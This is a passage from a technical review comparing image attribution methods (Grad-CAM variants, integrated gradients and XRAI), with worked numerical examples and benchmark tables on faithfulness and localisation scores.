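Because geometric means multiply, the first row is roughly the product of the other two. On a logarithmic scale, discarding the negative gradients accounts for about 70% of the improvement in the first column and over 90% in the second, and the alphas account for the rest.

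The title of Lerma and Lucas's paper calls the two methods equivalent, which fits the second column better than the first. Grad-CAM++ normally uses scores before softmax, where the alphas improved the average by 6%, and the ratio for a single image typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. After softmax, the typical difference was about 12%, probably because the gradient of a probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is at most a quarter. This makes $G$ smaller and moves the alphas closer to one half.

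These results come from one network and one dataset, and Lerma and Lucas call for tests on others. The ratio also rewards any map that leaves more of the image visible, so the gain from discarding negative gradients could partly come from broader maps.

### A check on six other networks

The results in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) extend the comparison, although the study was not designed to test Grad-CAM+. Cai applied several methods to all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. In six of the networks, one of the layers Cai used comes after a ReLU and directly before average pooling.

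Cai's comparison covers Grad-CAM+ only through GradCAM-E, which must produce the same heat map in these six networks. GradCAM-E multiplies each activation by its own gradient, sets negative products to zero and adds up the rest. Because the gradient is the same across each feature map in these networks and no activation is negative, GradCAM-E keeps the channels with positive gradients and drops the others, as Grad-CAM+ does.

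The table lists Cai's results for Average Drop, the mean percentage fall in confidence when the network sees only the darkened image (lower is better). It also lists what Cai calls complexity, in effect the map's average heat as a percentage. A higher value means a broader map.

| Network | Average Drop: Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM+ | Grad-CAM++ | Average heat: Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM+ | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
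| ResNet-18 | 18.73 | 19.84 | 19.86 | 38.84 | 41.96 | 41.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.84 | 14.26 | 14.27 | 38.42 | 41.74 | 41.16 |
| ResNet-101 | 12.83 | 13.18 | 13.17 | 38.43 | 41.64 | 41.04 |
| ResNet-152 | 12.44 | 12.59 | 12.62 | 38.22 | 41.32 | 40.71 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 12.19 | 12.59 | 12.54 | 43.06 | 46.33 | 45.81 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 18.27 | 18.96 | 18.92 | 40.23 | 44.30 | 44.00 |

Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ never differ by more than 0.05 points in Average Drop, so the alphas hardly matter in these networks either. But plain Grad-CAM does better than both in all six networks, by roughly 0.2 to 1.1 points. Discarding the negative gradients made the score slightly worse, even though it also made the maps broader, which should improve the score.

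Cai's set-up may partly explain the disagreement with Lerma and Lucas. Cai explained whichever class the network predicted, right or wrong, and took gradients of the class score plus the logarithm of its probability. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who used ordinary class scores, found a small advantage for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50.

The structure of the network could also matter, because in VGG-16 the gradient can be positive at some positions of a feature map and negative at others. Suppose the gradient is 0.4 at the five positions where the filter responds, −0.1 at 30 positions where it doesn't, and zero elsewhere. The sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a negative weight and darkens the five active positions, even though raising any of them would raise the score. The negative gradients only reflect what would happen if the pattern appeared elsewhere. Grad-CAM+ ignores them and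 gives the channel a positive weight, which in this case is more faithful.

In a network that ends in average pooling, all gradients within a feature map have the same sign, so discarding the negative ones only hides evidence against the class, as in the 2×2 example.

XGrad-CAM, a related method, handles the first case without discarding anything. In Cai's formula, it averages a map's gradients, weighted by the activations, so positions with zero activation don't count. The channel in the example gets a weight of 0.4. In the three-patch example, all three maps get equal weights whatever the size of the gradient, which is the result Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted from their alphas. In Cai's test on VGG-16, using the layer after the ReLU, XGrad-CAM had an Average Drop of 20.42, compared with 22.44 for Grad-CAM++ and 22.67 for Grad-CAM.

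### Unstable alphas and the test without the ReLU

Lerma and Lucas also argue that the formula for alpha is numerically unstable because its denominator, $2+G$, can come close to zero. Over the 10,000 images, they found alphas as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) similarly warns that the higher-order gradients may cause instability, especially in deep networks.

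These extreme values should be harmless in the usual case, where the feature maps come after a ReLU. Alpha becomes extreme only where $G$ is close to −2. After a ReLU, a feature map's total activation can't be negative, so $G$ is negative only where the gradient is, and Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. Every alpha that affects the result therefore comes from a positive gradient and lies between 0 and one half. This is a deduction from the formula, and neither source tested it.

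This protection disappears if a program takes the feature maps before the ReLU. Their total activation can then be negative, and a positive gradient can have a huge alpha. When Cai used VGG-16's last convolutional layer before the ReLU, the Average Drop of Grad-CAM++ rose to 67.26, close to the 74.95 from random channel weights. But methods without alphas also did badly there, and XGrad-CAM, at 77.24, was worse than random weights, so the result doesn't show that the alphas caused the rise.

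The protection also disappears if the gradients don't pass through a ReLU, which affects an experiment that both sides cite. To justify using only positive gradients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reran Grad-CAM++ without that ReLU, using VGG-16 and 2,510 images from Pascal VOC 2007. This version had an Average Drop of 32.43, compared with 28.54 for Grad-CAM and 19.53 for the full Grad-CAM++. It preserved the network's confidence better than Grad-CAM on only 26.09% of the images. Lerma and Lucas cite this as support for their view that the positive gradients are what matters.

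But Grad-CAM++ without the ReLU did clearly worse than Grad-CAM, so the alphas must have had some effect, most likely the extreme ones at negative gradients. If the alphas were all about one half, removing the ReLU would leave weights equal to half the sum of the gradients. That is a multiple of the average Grad-CAM uses, so the two methods should have performed about equally.

One position can ruin a channel's weight. Suppose a 14×14 feature map has a total activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 everywhere except at one position, where it is −0.199. At that position $G$ is −1.99 and alpha is 100, so it contributes −19.9 to the weight. The other 195 positions together contribute 0.93. If the one gradient were −0.201 instead, alpha would be −100 and the contribution would be +20.1. This change of 0.002 in one gradient would move the weight from about −19 to +21. Grad-CAM's weight would stay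 positive and hardly change.

Removing the ReLU therefore let negative evidence count but also let in the unstable alphas, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the damage. The direct comparison between Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM is better evidence on whether discarding negative gradients helps, because neither method uses alphas.

### Broader maps that may be less specific to the class

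When the feature maps come after a ReLU, Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ never subtract heat anywhere, while Grad-CAM does. This would explain why, in Cai's six networks, Grad-CAM++ maps had 2.5 to 3.8 points more average heat than Grad-CAM maps. In EfficientNet-B0, whose activations can be negative, Grad-CAM++ maps had less average heat than Grad-CAM maps (23.21 versus 25.98).

The subtraction also helps tell classes apart. For example, a photograph might show a cat and a dog, and a network might have three channels that respond to fur, cat ears and dog snouts. Fur raises both class scores, cat ears raise the cat score and lower the dog score, and dog snouts do the reverse. All the weights are 1 or −1, and each active position has a value of 4.

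| Heat for the class "cat" | At the cat | At the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Fur (weight 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Cat ears (weight 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Dog snout (weight −1) | 0 | −4 |
| All channels, as in Grad-CAM | 8 | 0 |
| Positive weights only, as in Grad-CAM+ | 8 | 4 |

Grad-CAM marks only the cat. Grad-CAM+ also shows the dog at half brightness, because it no longer subtracts the snout feature. Subtracting features of another class keeps the dog out of the cat's map, so the usual reason for dropping negative gradients, that they mark such features, is here a good reason to keep them.

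Cai shows the same effect in a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, using ResNet-18. Whichever animal is the class to explain, Grad-CAM++ and GradCAM-E also highlight the other one, while Grad-CAM mostly highlights the right animal. Cai then made maps for the class that the network scored lowest, an orchid called yellow lady's slipper. Grad-CAM highlighted almost nothing, but Grad-CAM++ still marked the animals. Rescaling probably adds to this, because it makes even faint remaining values look bright.

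From such examples, Cai concludes that methods of this kind tend to find the most prominent objects in an image and don't really explain the prediction. If that is right, Grad-CAM++ could score well on localisation for a reason that has little to do with the model's decision. The survey of biomedical methods instead credits Grad-CAM++ with better class discrimination. The arithmetic supports Cai's conclusion, at least for networks that end in average pooling, but the photograph only illustrates it. A proper test would be to draw maps for two classes in each of many images and measure how much they overlap.

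## How XRAI turns pixel attributions into ranked regions

XRAI starts from a separate value for every pixel, computed with integrated gradients. This avoids a limit of Grad-CAM++, which gives each channel a single number and so cannot change the balance between two positions in the same channel. XRAI then adds up the pixel values over segments of the picture. The classifier affects only the pixel values, because the segments depend only on the picture's colours.

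### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a network's output with respect to a pixel shows the effect of a tiny change to that pixel, but it is a poor measure of what the pixel contributed, because the output can saturate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input zero attribution, even though the input alone determines the output.

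Integrated gradients looks at the whole way up instead of only the end point. The user picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black one. The method then fades from the baseline to the actual image $x$ in a straight line and collects the gradients along the way. With $F$ for the network's output for the class, normally its probability after softmax, the attribution of pixel value $i$ is

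$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is how far the pixel value moved from the baseline. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. The input moved by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

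That equals the change in output, and it always does. The attributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. If the model's score for the baseline is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to check this score first.

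Completeness fixes the total attribution, so every smooth path from the baseline to the image gives the same total, but different paths divide it differently among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. In the one-input example, where the exact attribution is 1, five evenly spaced steps give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the program needs more steps.

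### Black pixels and the second baseline

With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution however much the network relies on it, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a black beetle whose centre gets no attribution, while bright pixels in the background get some. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. The O'Reilly chapter *Explainability for Image Data* shows that the two baselines give very different maps for an image of a white cockatoo.

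XRAI averages the attributions from a black baseline and a white one. For example, a network might take a single pixel $x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and output $1 - x$, so that the darkest pixel gets the highest score. For a black pixel, the black baseline gives an attribution of 0, even though that pixel determines the output. The white baseline gives $(0-1)\times(-1) = 1$, so the average is 0.5.

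Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that this gives every pixel an equal chance, because its distances from black and white always add up to 1. But the formula uses signed differences, which have opposite signs for the two baselines. A mid-grey pixel in the same network gets −0.5 from the black baseline and +0.5 from the white one, which average to zero. For any linear network, averaging the two baselines is equivalent to using a single grey one, so the blind spot moves from black to grey. In a real network, the gradients along the two paths differ, so exact cancellation should be rare. The second baseline fixes the fault with the beetle, but the attributions still depend on a pixel's brightness.

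An alternative is to average over several baselines of random noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues decided against this because the map would change from run to run and the noise can leave its own patterns in the attributions.

### A decisive pixel with no attribution

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed XRAI mainly to address a different fault, which they demonstrate on an artificial "image" of two pixels. They define a function on a 20×20 grid of pixel values. It equals 1 where both pixels are 127 and takes random values between 0 and 0.5 at the other grid points, with smooth interpolation between points. A classifier that outputs "yes" when the function is above 0.5 would change its answer if either pixel moved from 127 to a neighbouring grid point, so both pixels are decisive.

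At the peak the gradient is zero, so methods that use only the gradient at the image give both pixels an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients does better but can still give one of the two pixels zero. Its path is like a walk to the summit from the south-west, and it splits the height gained on each stretch between the steps east and the steps north. If the ground rises only towards the east along the whole route, the eastward steps get credit for the entire climb and the northward steps get none, even though a step in either direction from the summit leads down.

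The gradients along the path from black to the image can depend on arbitrary values far from the image itself. Kapishnikov and colleagues regard this as the real defect, because two networks that behave identically around an image can give different attributions for it if training left them different elsewhere. This can matter for photographs too. In O'Reilly's cockatoo example, the network is over 98% confident when the image has faded in by only about 15%, and beyond 20% the gradients are close to zero. Nearly all the attribution therefore comes from versions of the photograph so dark that they are probably unlike anything in the network's training data.

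Kapishnikov and colleagues designed the two-pixel function to test a minimum requirement for attribution methods, which they call the Perturbation-ε axiom. If setting input $x_i$ to zero, with all others fixed, changes the output by $\Delta y$, then the attribution must satisfy

$$\mathrm{attr}(x_i) \geq \varepsilon\,\Delta y$$

for a given $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The formula makes sense if $\Delta y$ stands for the fall in the output. With a small $\varepsilon$ it demands very little, only that an input whose removal lowers the output gets some positive attribution.

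Sundararajan and colleagues had already described a function on which integrated gradients fails this requirement, though they discuss it for another purpose. The function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). $x_1$ is smaller along the whole path, so it gets the full attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

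They don't consider this an error, because the second input could fall from 3 to 1 without changing the output, so $x_1$ can reasonably be called the critical input. They describe the choice between this answer and an even split as somewhat subjective. Their defence doesn't apply to the two-pixel test, where neither pixel could fall without changing the output.

The axiom cannot detect the blind spot that made the second baseline necessary. It defines removal as setting an input to zero, which for a pixel means black. Removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so $\Delta y$ is zero and an attribution of zero satisfies the axiom.

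### What adding up the pixels repairs

In the two-pixel test, the sum of the two attributions is reliable even when the individual attributions are not, because completeness fixes the sum. Kapishnikov and colleagues write that this sum is always 1.0. But by their definition, the function can be as high as 0.5 at the baseline, so the sum should lie between 0.5 and 1 and can't be zero. They conclude that attributions are more trustworthy for larger regions than for single pixels.

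The two-pixel example gives limited support for summing over a region of a photograph, because completeness applies only to the whole image, and in the example the two pixels are the whole image. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example with the minimum belong to different segments, the segment with $x_2$ still gets a sum of zero. Summing helps when the pixels that share credit arbitrarily lie in the same segment, which is probably common for neighbouring pixels on one object and less common for two objects that the network needs together.

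Kapishnikov and colleagues also appeal to completeness in an example with a cat and a dog. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the output for "cat" from about 0 to 1.0, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6. They infer that the dog's region must have an attribution of −0.4, but integrated gradients can give a different number for a function with these outputs. Let the output be $c\,(1 - 0.4d)$, where $c$ and $d$ measure how far the cat and the dog have faded in, from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients fades both in together and gives the cat 0.8 and the dog −0.2. The signs are right and the total is 0.6, as completeness requires, but removing the dog would change the output by 0.4, twice the size of its attribution.

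The sign of an attribution matters more in XRAI than its exact size. XRAI adds up signed values, so a region that counts against the class gets a negative sum and ranks at the bottom. If a program took absolute values first, as O'Reilly's code does when it displays integrated gradients, the dog would look like evidence for the cat.

Summing signed attributions can also remove areas with strong pixel attributions, because positive and negative values cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues show this happening in a photograph of a balloon and count it as an advantage, which it is if the values are noise. But Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network for diabetic eye disease in which the edges of lesions had positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, which they took as a sign that the network focuses on the boundary. The attributions in a segment covering a whole lesion could sum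 to nearly zero, so XRAI would rank the lesion low even though the network used it.

### Cutting the image into segments

XRAI segments the image with an algorithm by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, which treats every pixel as a node in a graph and links neighbouring pixels. The algorithm starts with each pixel as its own segment. It then checks the links in order, from the most similar pair of pixels to the least similar, and merges the two segments a link connects if the difference between them is small compared with the variation inside each. Raising a scale parameter makes merging easier and so favours larger segments, but a small patch can still stay separate if it contrasts strongly with its surroundings.

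No single scale suits every picture, since one value may split a bird into feathers and another may merge it with a branch. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore run the algorithm six times, with scales of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200, and pool the segments, dropping any smaller than 20 pixels. Each run covers the image once, so the pooled segments cover it about six times and overlap heavily.

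XRAI also enlarges every remaining segment by 5 pixels on all sides. Segment boundaries tend to follow edges in the picture, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together, so the enlarged segment should include both.

This enlargement affects small segments far more than large ones. A 5×5-pixel square grows from 25 pixels to more than 200, and a 50×50 square grows from 2,500 to about 3,600. If the added rim has no attribution, the small square's average attribution falls to about an eighth, while the large square's falls by less than a third. This penalizes small details regardless of how the network used them.

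### Ranking the segments

With the attributions $A_i$ and the pool of segments, XRAI builds up a mask $M$, the part of the image selected so far. The mask starts out empty. In each round, the algorithm computes a gain for every segment $s$ still in the pool:

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)}.$$

The notation $s \setminus M$ means the pixels of segment $s$ that are not yet in the mask $M$, so the gain is the average attribution over the pixels that the segment would add. XRAI adds the segment with the highest gain to the mask, removes it from the pool, and repeats this until the mask covers the image or the pool is empty. It ranks the added areas by the order in which they enter the mask.

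A small example shows how this plays out. Segment A, the head of a dog, has 10 pixels with attributions that sum to 6. Segment B is the whole dog. It has 20 pixels, including all of A, and a sum of 8. Segment C, a second dog, has 8 pixels and a sum of 4. Segment D is background, with 30 pixels and a sum of −1. (Only the proportions matter. Real segments are larger, and attributions of a probability cannot total more than 1.)

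| Round | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | Gain of D | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/8 = 0.50 | −1/30 = −0.03 | A |
| 2 | | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.03 | C |
| 3 | | 0.20 | | −0.03 | Rest of B |
| 4 | | | | −0.03 | D |

XRAI adds the head first because it has the highest attribution per pixel, even though B has the largest sum. Once the head is in the mask, B would add only the body's 10 pixels, whose attributions sum to 2, so XRAI adds the second dog before the first dog's body. A user who asks for the top 31% of this image (18 of its 58 pixels) sees the first dog's head and all of the second dog.

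Kapishnikov and colleagues report the same behaviour on photographs. XRAI can select separate areas early, such as both eyes and the snout of a spaniel, whereas Grad-CAM tends to start from one spot and expand it. Because XRAI's formula divides by area, a small segment with high attributions ranks low only if it falls under the 20-pixel limit or the 5-pixel enlargement dilutes it. The formula therefore doesn't support the suggestion in O'Reilly's chapter that a region like the cockatoo's eye would rank low even if its pixels had high attributions.

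If a program colours each new area with its gain, the heat map preserves the total of the attributions. In the example, 10 pixels at 0.6, 8 at 0.5, 10 at 0.2 and 30 at −1/30 add up to 11, the sum over all pixels. But the heat is even within each area, so if all of A's attribution came from two pixels at the dog's nose, the other eight would look just as hot. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* lists another common requirement, Dummy: an input with no effect on the output must get an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients satisfies it, but averaging over segments breaks it. The averaging also fills in the outline of an object, which could by itself improve the overlap with outlines people have drawn.

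### Variants of the gain

Kapishnikov and colleagues print a slightly different algorithm from the one they used for their results. They write in a footnote that the reported results use a gain computed over the union of the segment and the mask, and that computing it over only the new pixels can work better.

The union version scores each segment by the average attribution the whole mask would have after adding it. This gives the same order in the example. Once the head is in the mask, adding the second dog would bring the average to 10/18 = 0.56, while adding the first dog's body would bring it to 8/20 = 0.40.

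But the two rules can pick different regions. Suppose the mask has 10 pixels whose attributions sum to 6. One candidate would add 2 pixels with a sum of 0.2, and another would add 20 pixels with a sum of 8. The printed rule compares the averages over the new pixels, 0.1 and 0.4, so it picks the larger candidate. The union rule compares the averages over the enlarged mask, 6.2/12 = 0.52 and 14/30 = 0.47, so it picks the smaller candidate, which lowers the mask's average less. The union rule thus favours small additions, and it may add a large second object only after small regions with little attribution.

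Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, which documents a commercial version, describes a simpler method, in which XRAI computes each segment's average attribution and sorts the segments by it. Taken literally, this means scoring every segment once and never updating the scores, which would be faster. The order in the example is still A, C, B, D. If the second dog's sum were 2.4 instead of 4, its average would be 0.3. A single sort would then place the whole first dog, at 0.4, ahead of it, although most of that 0.4 comes from the head, which is already in the mask. The printed algorithm would still add the second dog first, because the first dog's body averages only 0.2. The documentation may just be a summary that leaves out the updating.

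### Differences from class activation maps

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ need a convolutional layer, and the heat map depends on which layer the user picks. XRAI needs only the gradients of the model's output with respect to the input pixels, so the user has no layer to choose and can also apply it to image models without feature maps.

XRAI's maps also have the full resolution of the input instead of that of a coarse grid, so a boundary can follow a dog's ear to within a few pixels. Because this precision comes from the photograph, a sharp line along the ear doesn't mean that the network distinguishes the ear from what is behind it.

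Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues raise a related objection in *SWAG*. Neither the overlapping segments nor the 5-pixel enlargement takes account of how the network processes the image, so a region that the network treats as one thing may be split among several segments. Their method can build the segments from gradients instead of colours, or from both. This could make the segments fit the network better, but errors in the gradients would then distort the segments' shapes as well as their values.

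XRAI users don't have to choose a layer, but they do have to choose the baselines, the number of steps, the six scales, the minimum region size, how far to enlarge each region and the form of the gain. Using six scales makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but all six runs use the same algorithm and colours, so every scale may miss the boundary between a grey cat and a grey carpet.

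XRAI also needs more computation than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while XRAI takes one of each for every step and every baseline, so 100 steps with two baselines take 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Hartley and colleagues describe XRAI as computationally demanding and compare it in this respect with LIME, which hides random combinations of segments and fits a simple model to the outputs. They report that LIME typically takes 1,000 forward passes and that RISE, which uses random masks, takes 4,000 to 8,000. So XRAI is slow compared with Grad-CAM, but O'Reilly's chapter can reasonably list speed among its advantages over LIME.

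Ranking the segments adds computation that doesn't involve the network. XRAI recalculates the gain of every remaining segment in each round, so 1,000 segments can require about 500,000 calculations, each a sum over part of the image. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of segments.

### Software and current use

The original XRAI code is part of the *Saliency Library* from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group. The library's main version works with any machine learning framework, because the user supplies a function that runs the model and returns the gradients. The library also includes Grad-CAM, but not Grad-CAM++. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists the repository as archived and last changed in March 2024, so corrections are unlikely.

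According to O'Reilly's chapter, the library uses 100 steps by default. The chapter also shows that a display can easily misstate a ranking. Its code for showing the "top 30%" of a cockatoo image keeps all values above the 60th percentile, which is up to 40% of the image. The share can be smaller because pixels in one region have the same value, so they are kept or dropped together.

Google Cloud still offers XRAI in its Vertex AI service. According to the settings page, updated in May 2026, users can choose 1 to 100 steps, and Google recommends starting at 50 and increasing the number until the attributions add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues sometimes needed up to 300 steps for an error of 5%, so some networks may not reach that accuracy within 100 steps.

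The service also has two options that the original method lacks. One uses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. The other replaces the plain baseline with a heavily blurred copy of the image. Google's pages differ on which baselines apply without these options. The introduction describes a black and a white baseline as part of the method, while the settings page mentions only a black image as the alternative to the blurred one. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* says users can specify two baselines to improve the results, and warns that attributions may change significantly with the baseline. Anyone who reports XRAI maps from this service should therefore state which baselines they set.

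Google recommends XRAI for natural photographs with several objects and good contrast. It advises against XRAI for very tall or wide images and for low-contrast images such as X-rays, for which it recommends plain integrated gradients. The X-ray advice fits how the segmentation works. A faint shadow on a lung has no clear edge, so the algorithm may merge it with healthy tissue, and averaging over the large segment would then hide the shadow's strong attribution. A bright letter R in the corner has sharp edges and would probably get its own segment. If a network used both, XRAI could rank the letter far above the shadow because the letter is easier to segment.

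## Localisation on photographs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM++ locates objects on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on the training images and drew heat maps for the validation images. They kept only images with boxes for at least one of the network's five top-scoring classes.

### The overlap score

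Chattopadhyay and colleagues rescaled each heat map to run from 0 to 1 and selected the pixels above a threshold $\delta$. They then computed

$$\mathrm{Loc}(\delta) = \frac{\text{selected pixels inside the boxes}}{\text{area of the boxes} + \text{selected pixels outside the boxes}}.$$

This is the usual intersection over union, which divides the area the boxes and the selection share by the area they cover together. If the boxes cover 30 pixels and the map selects 20 pixels inside them and 10 outside, the score is 20/40 = 0.5. When an image has several boxes for the class, the formula pools them.

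| Threshold $\delta$ | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The near tie at zero is weak evidence about either method. A map with some heat at every position selects the whole image, so its score is the share of the image inside the boxes. Two methods that spread a little heat almost everywhere would get nearly the same score, wherever their hottest points were.

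Grad-CAM++ has a clear lead at the other two thresholds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues see the growing lead as support for their view that Grad-CAM shows objects too faintly. They may be right, but a difference in brightness would also make the comparison hard to interpret, because a brighter map can score higher at a fixed threshold without locating the object better.

### Why a fixed threshold favours broader maps

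Suppose a dog fills a 40-pixel box in a 100-pixel image. One heat map gives the dog's head a value of 1 and the rest of the dog 0.16. A second map contains the square root of every value in the first. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of the values, so both maps rank the pixels the same way.

| | First map | Square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Head (10 pixels) | 1 | 1 |
| Rest of the dog (30 pixels) | 0.16 | 0.4 |
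| Nearby background (50 pixels) | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Distant background (10 pixels) | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap at threshold 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Overlap at threshold 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Overlap at threshold 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Share of all heat that is on the dog | 88% | 69% |

At a threshold of 0.25, the first map selects only the head and the second selects the whole dog, so the second appears four times as good. At 0.1, the first map scores higher. With the best threshold for each map, both score 1.00, as they should, because they have the same ranking.

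As in this example, the two methods tie on VOC at a threshold of 0, and Grad-CAM++ leads at 0.25. Grad-CAM++ can also be expected to produce brighter maps, because its positive-only weights never subtract heat. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report scores at three thresholds, and the best is 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM, a gap half as large as the one at 0.25. Grad-CAM may score higher still somewhere between 0 and 0.25, where they report no scores.

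A fixed threshold has some merit, because people view heat maps in a fixed range of colours and tend to overlook the faint parts. A brighter map may therefore show them more of the object. But this is an advantage in display, and anyone could get it by taking square roots of Grad-CAM's values.

### Tests that choose the threshold for each method

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, used this argument against research on weakly supervised localisation, which trains a classifier on class labels alone and then draws boxes from its heat maps. They re-examined five methods that try to make CAM maps cover more of the object, for example by hiding random patches of the training images so that the network can't rely on a bird's head alone. Published scores on bird photographs, measured as the share of images with both the class and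 the box correct, had risen from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3%.

Choe and colleagues gave every method its best threshold and the same number of annotated images for tuning, and scored localisation separately from classification. CAM averaged 63.8% over three datasets and three networks, and the best later method averaged 64.0%. In one of their examples, CAM marks a duck's face while two later methods spread heat over its body, but the best bounding boxes from all three are about equally good.

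The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), uses stricter scores and evaluates each network at the end of training instead of at the point where it performed best. With these changes, all five methods averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM. Neither version tests Grad-CAM++, which, unlike the five methods, does not change how the classifier is trained. So these results show how misleading a fixed threshold can be, but not how Grad-CAM++ would perform without one.

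Choosing the best threshold on the test images requires annotations, which a user may not have. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) measures how much this choice affects accuracy. For CAM on bird photographs with a ResNet-50, accuracy was 70.40% when the researchers chose both model and threshold on the test images, and 69.20% when they used separate validation images. When they replaced people's boxes with boxes from one algorithm, moving only the choice of threshold to the validation images cut accuracy from 69.89% to 27.97%. A badly chosen threshold can therefore affect accuracy far more than the difference between two heat map methods.

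*F-CAM* (2021) directly compares Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ at their best thresholds, using two datasets from the protocol of Choe and colleagues. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and its score is the percentage of images in which the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than half. OpenImages has 100 varied classes with outlined objects, and its score averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map selects.

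| Method | Birds: VGG-16 | Birds: Inception | Birds: ResNet-50 | Birds: mean | OpenImages: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 84.1 | 63.3 | 81.9 | 76.4 | 61.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 69.3 | 62.3 | 73.1 | 68.2 | 61.2 |
| XGrad-CAM | 69.3 | 60.9 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 61.0 |
| Blob in the centre of every image | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 45.8 |

Grad-CAM++ leads by 8.2 points on birds but only 0.3 on OpenImages. The method in the last row needs no classifier, and it finds most of the birds because photographers tend to put them in the middle of the picture.

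The methods did not all explain the same classifier. The researchers trained networks for each method and kept the version that localised best on validation images. Choe and colleagues have since advised against this because the peaks are partly noise. Comparing Grad-CAM with XGrad-CAM shows how much it matters. All the networks end in average pooling, where the gradient is constant across a feature map, so the two methods should give identical maps for the same classifier. Their box scores on birds still differ by up to 1.4 points. With ResNet-50, the share of images with both the right class and the right box was 32.3% for Grad-CAM and 48.3% for XGrad-CAM, so the classifiers clearly differed. The lead of Grad-CAM++ with Inception is within the 1.4 points of noise, but its leads of 14.8 points with VGG-16 and 8.8 with ResNet-50 are probably real.

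Grad-CAM++ may gain more on birds because every class in CUB is a bird, so the evidence against one species often lies on the bird itself. If a filter responds to a wing pattern that is typical of other species, Grad-CAM darkens the wing and Grad-CAM++ does not, so its box fits the bird better. In OpenImages, the other classes are mostly different kinds of object, which are often absent from the picture, so Grad-CAM++ has less to gain. This explanation follows from the formulas, but *F-CAM* does not test it. The two datasets also use different scores, which could account for part of the difference.

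Choe and colleagues also explain why localisation does not test faithfulness, even with the best threshold. Most photographs of ducks show water but few show the feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch with feet. A map that correctly shows how strongly each patch indicates a duck will then be hotter on the water than on the feet. No threshold can select the whole duck without also selecting water, so the map will get a lower localisation score even though it is correct.

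Someone who only wants boxes has better tools than heat maps. Choe and colleagues trained a simple model to mark birds directly, using about five annotated photographs per species. It scored 92.0%, compared with 70.8% for the best weakly supervised method in their test.

### The share of heat inside the box

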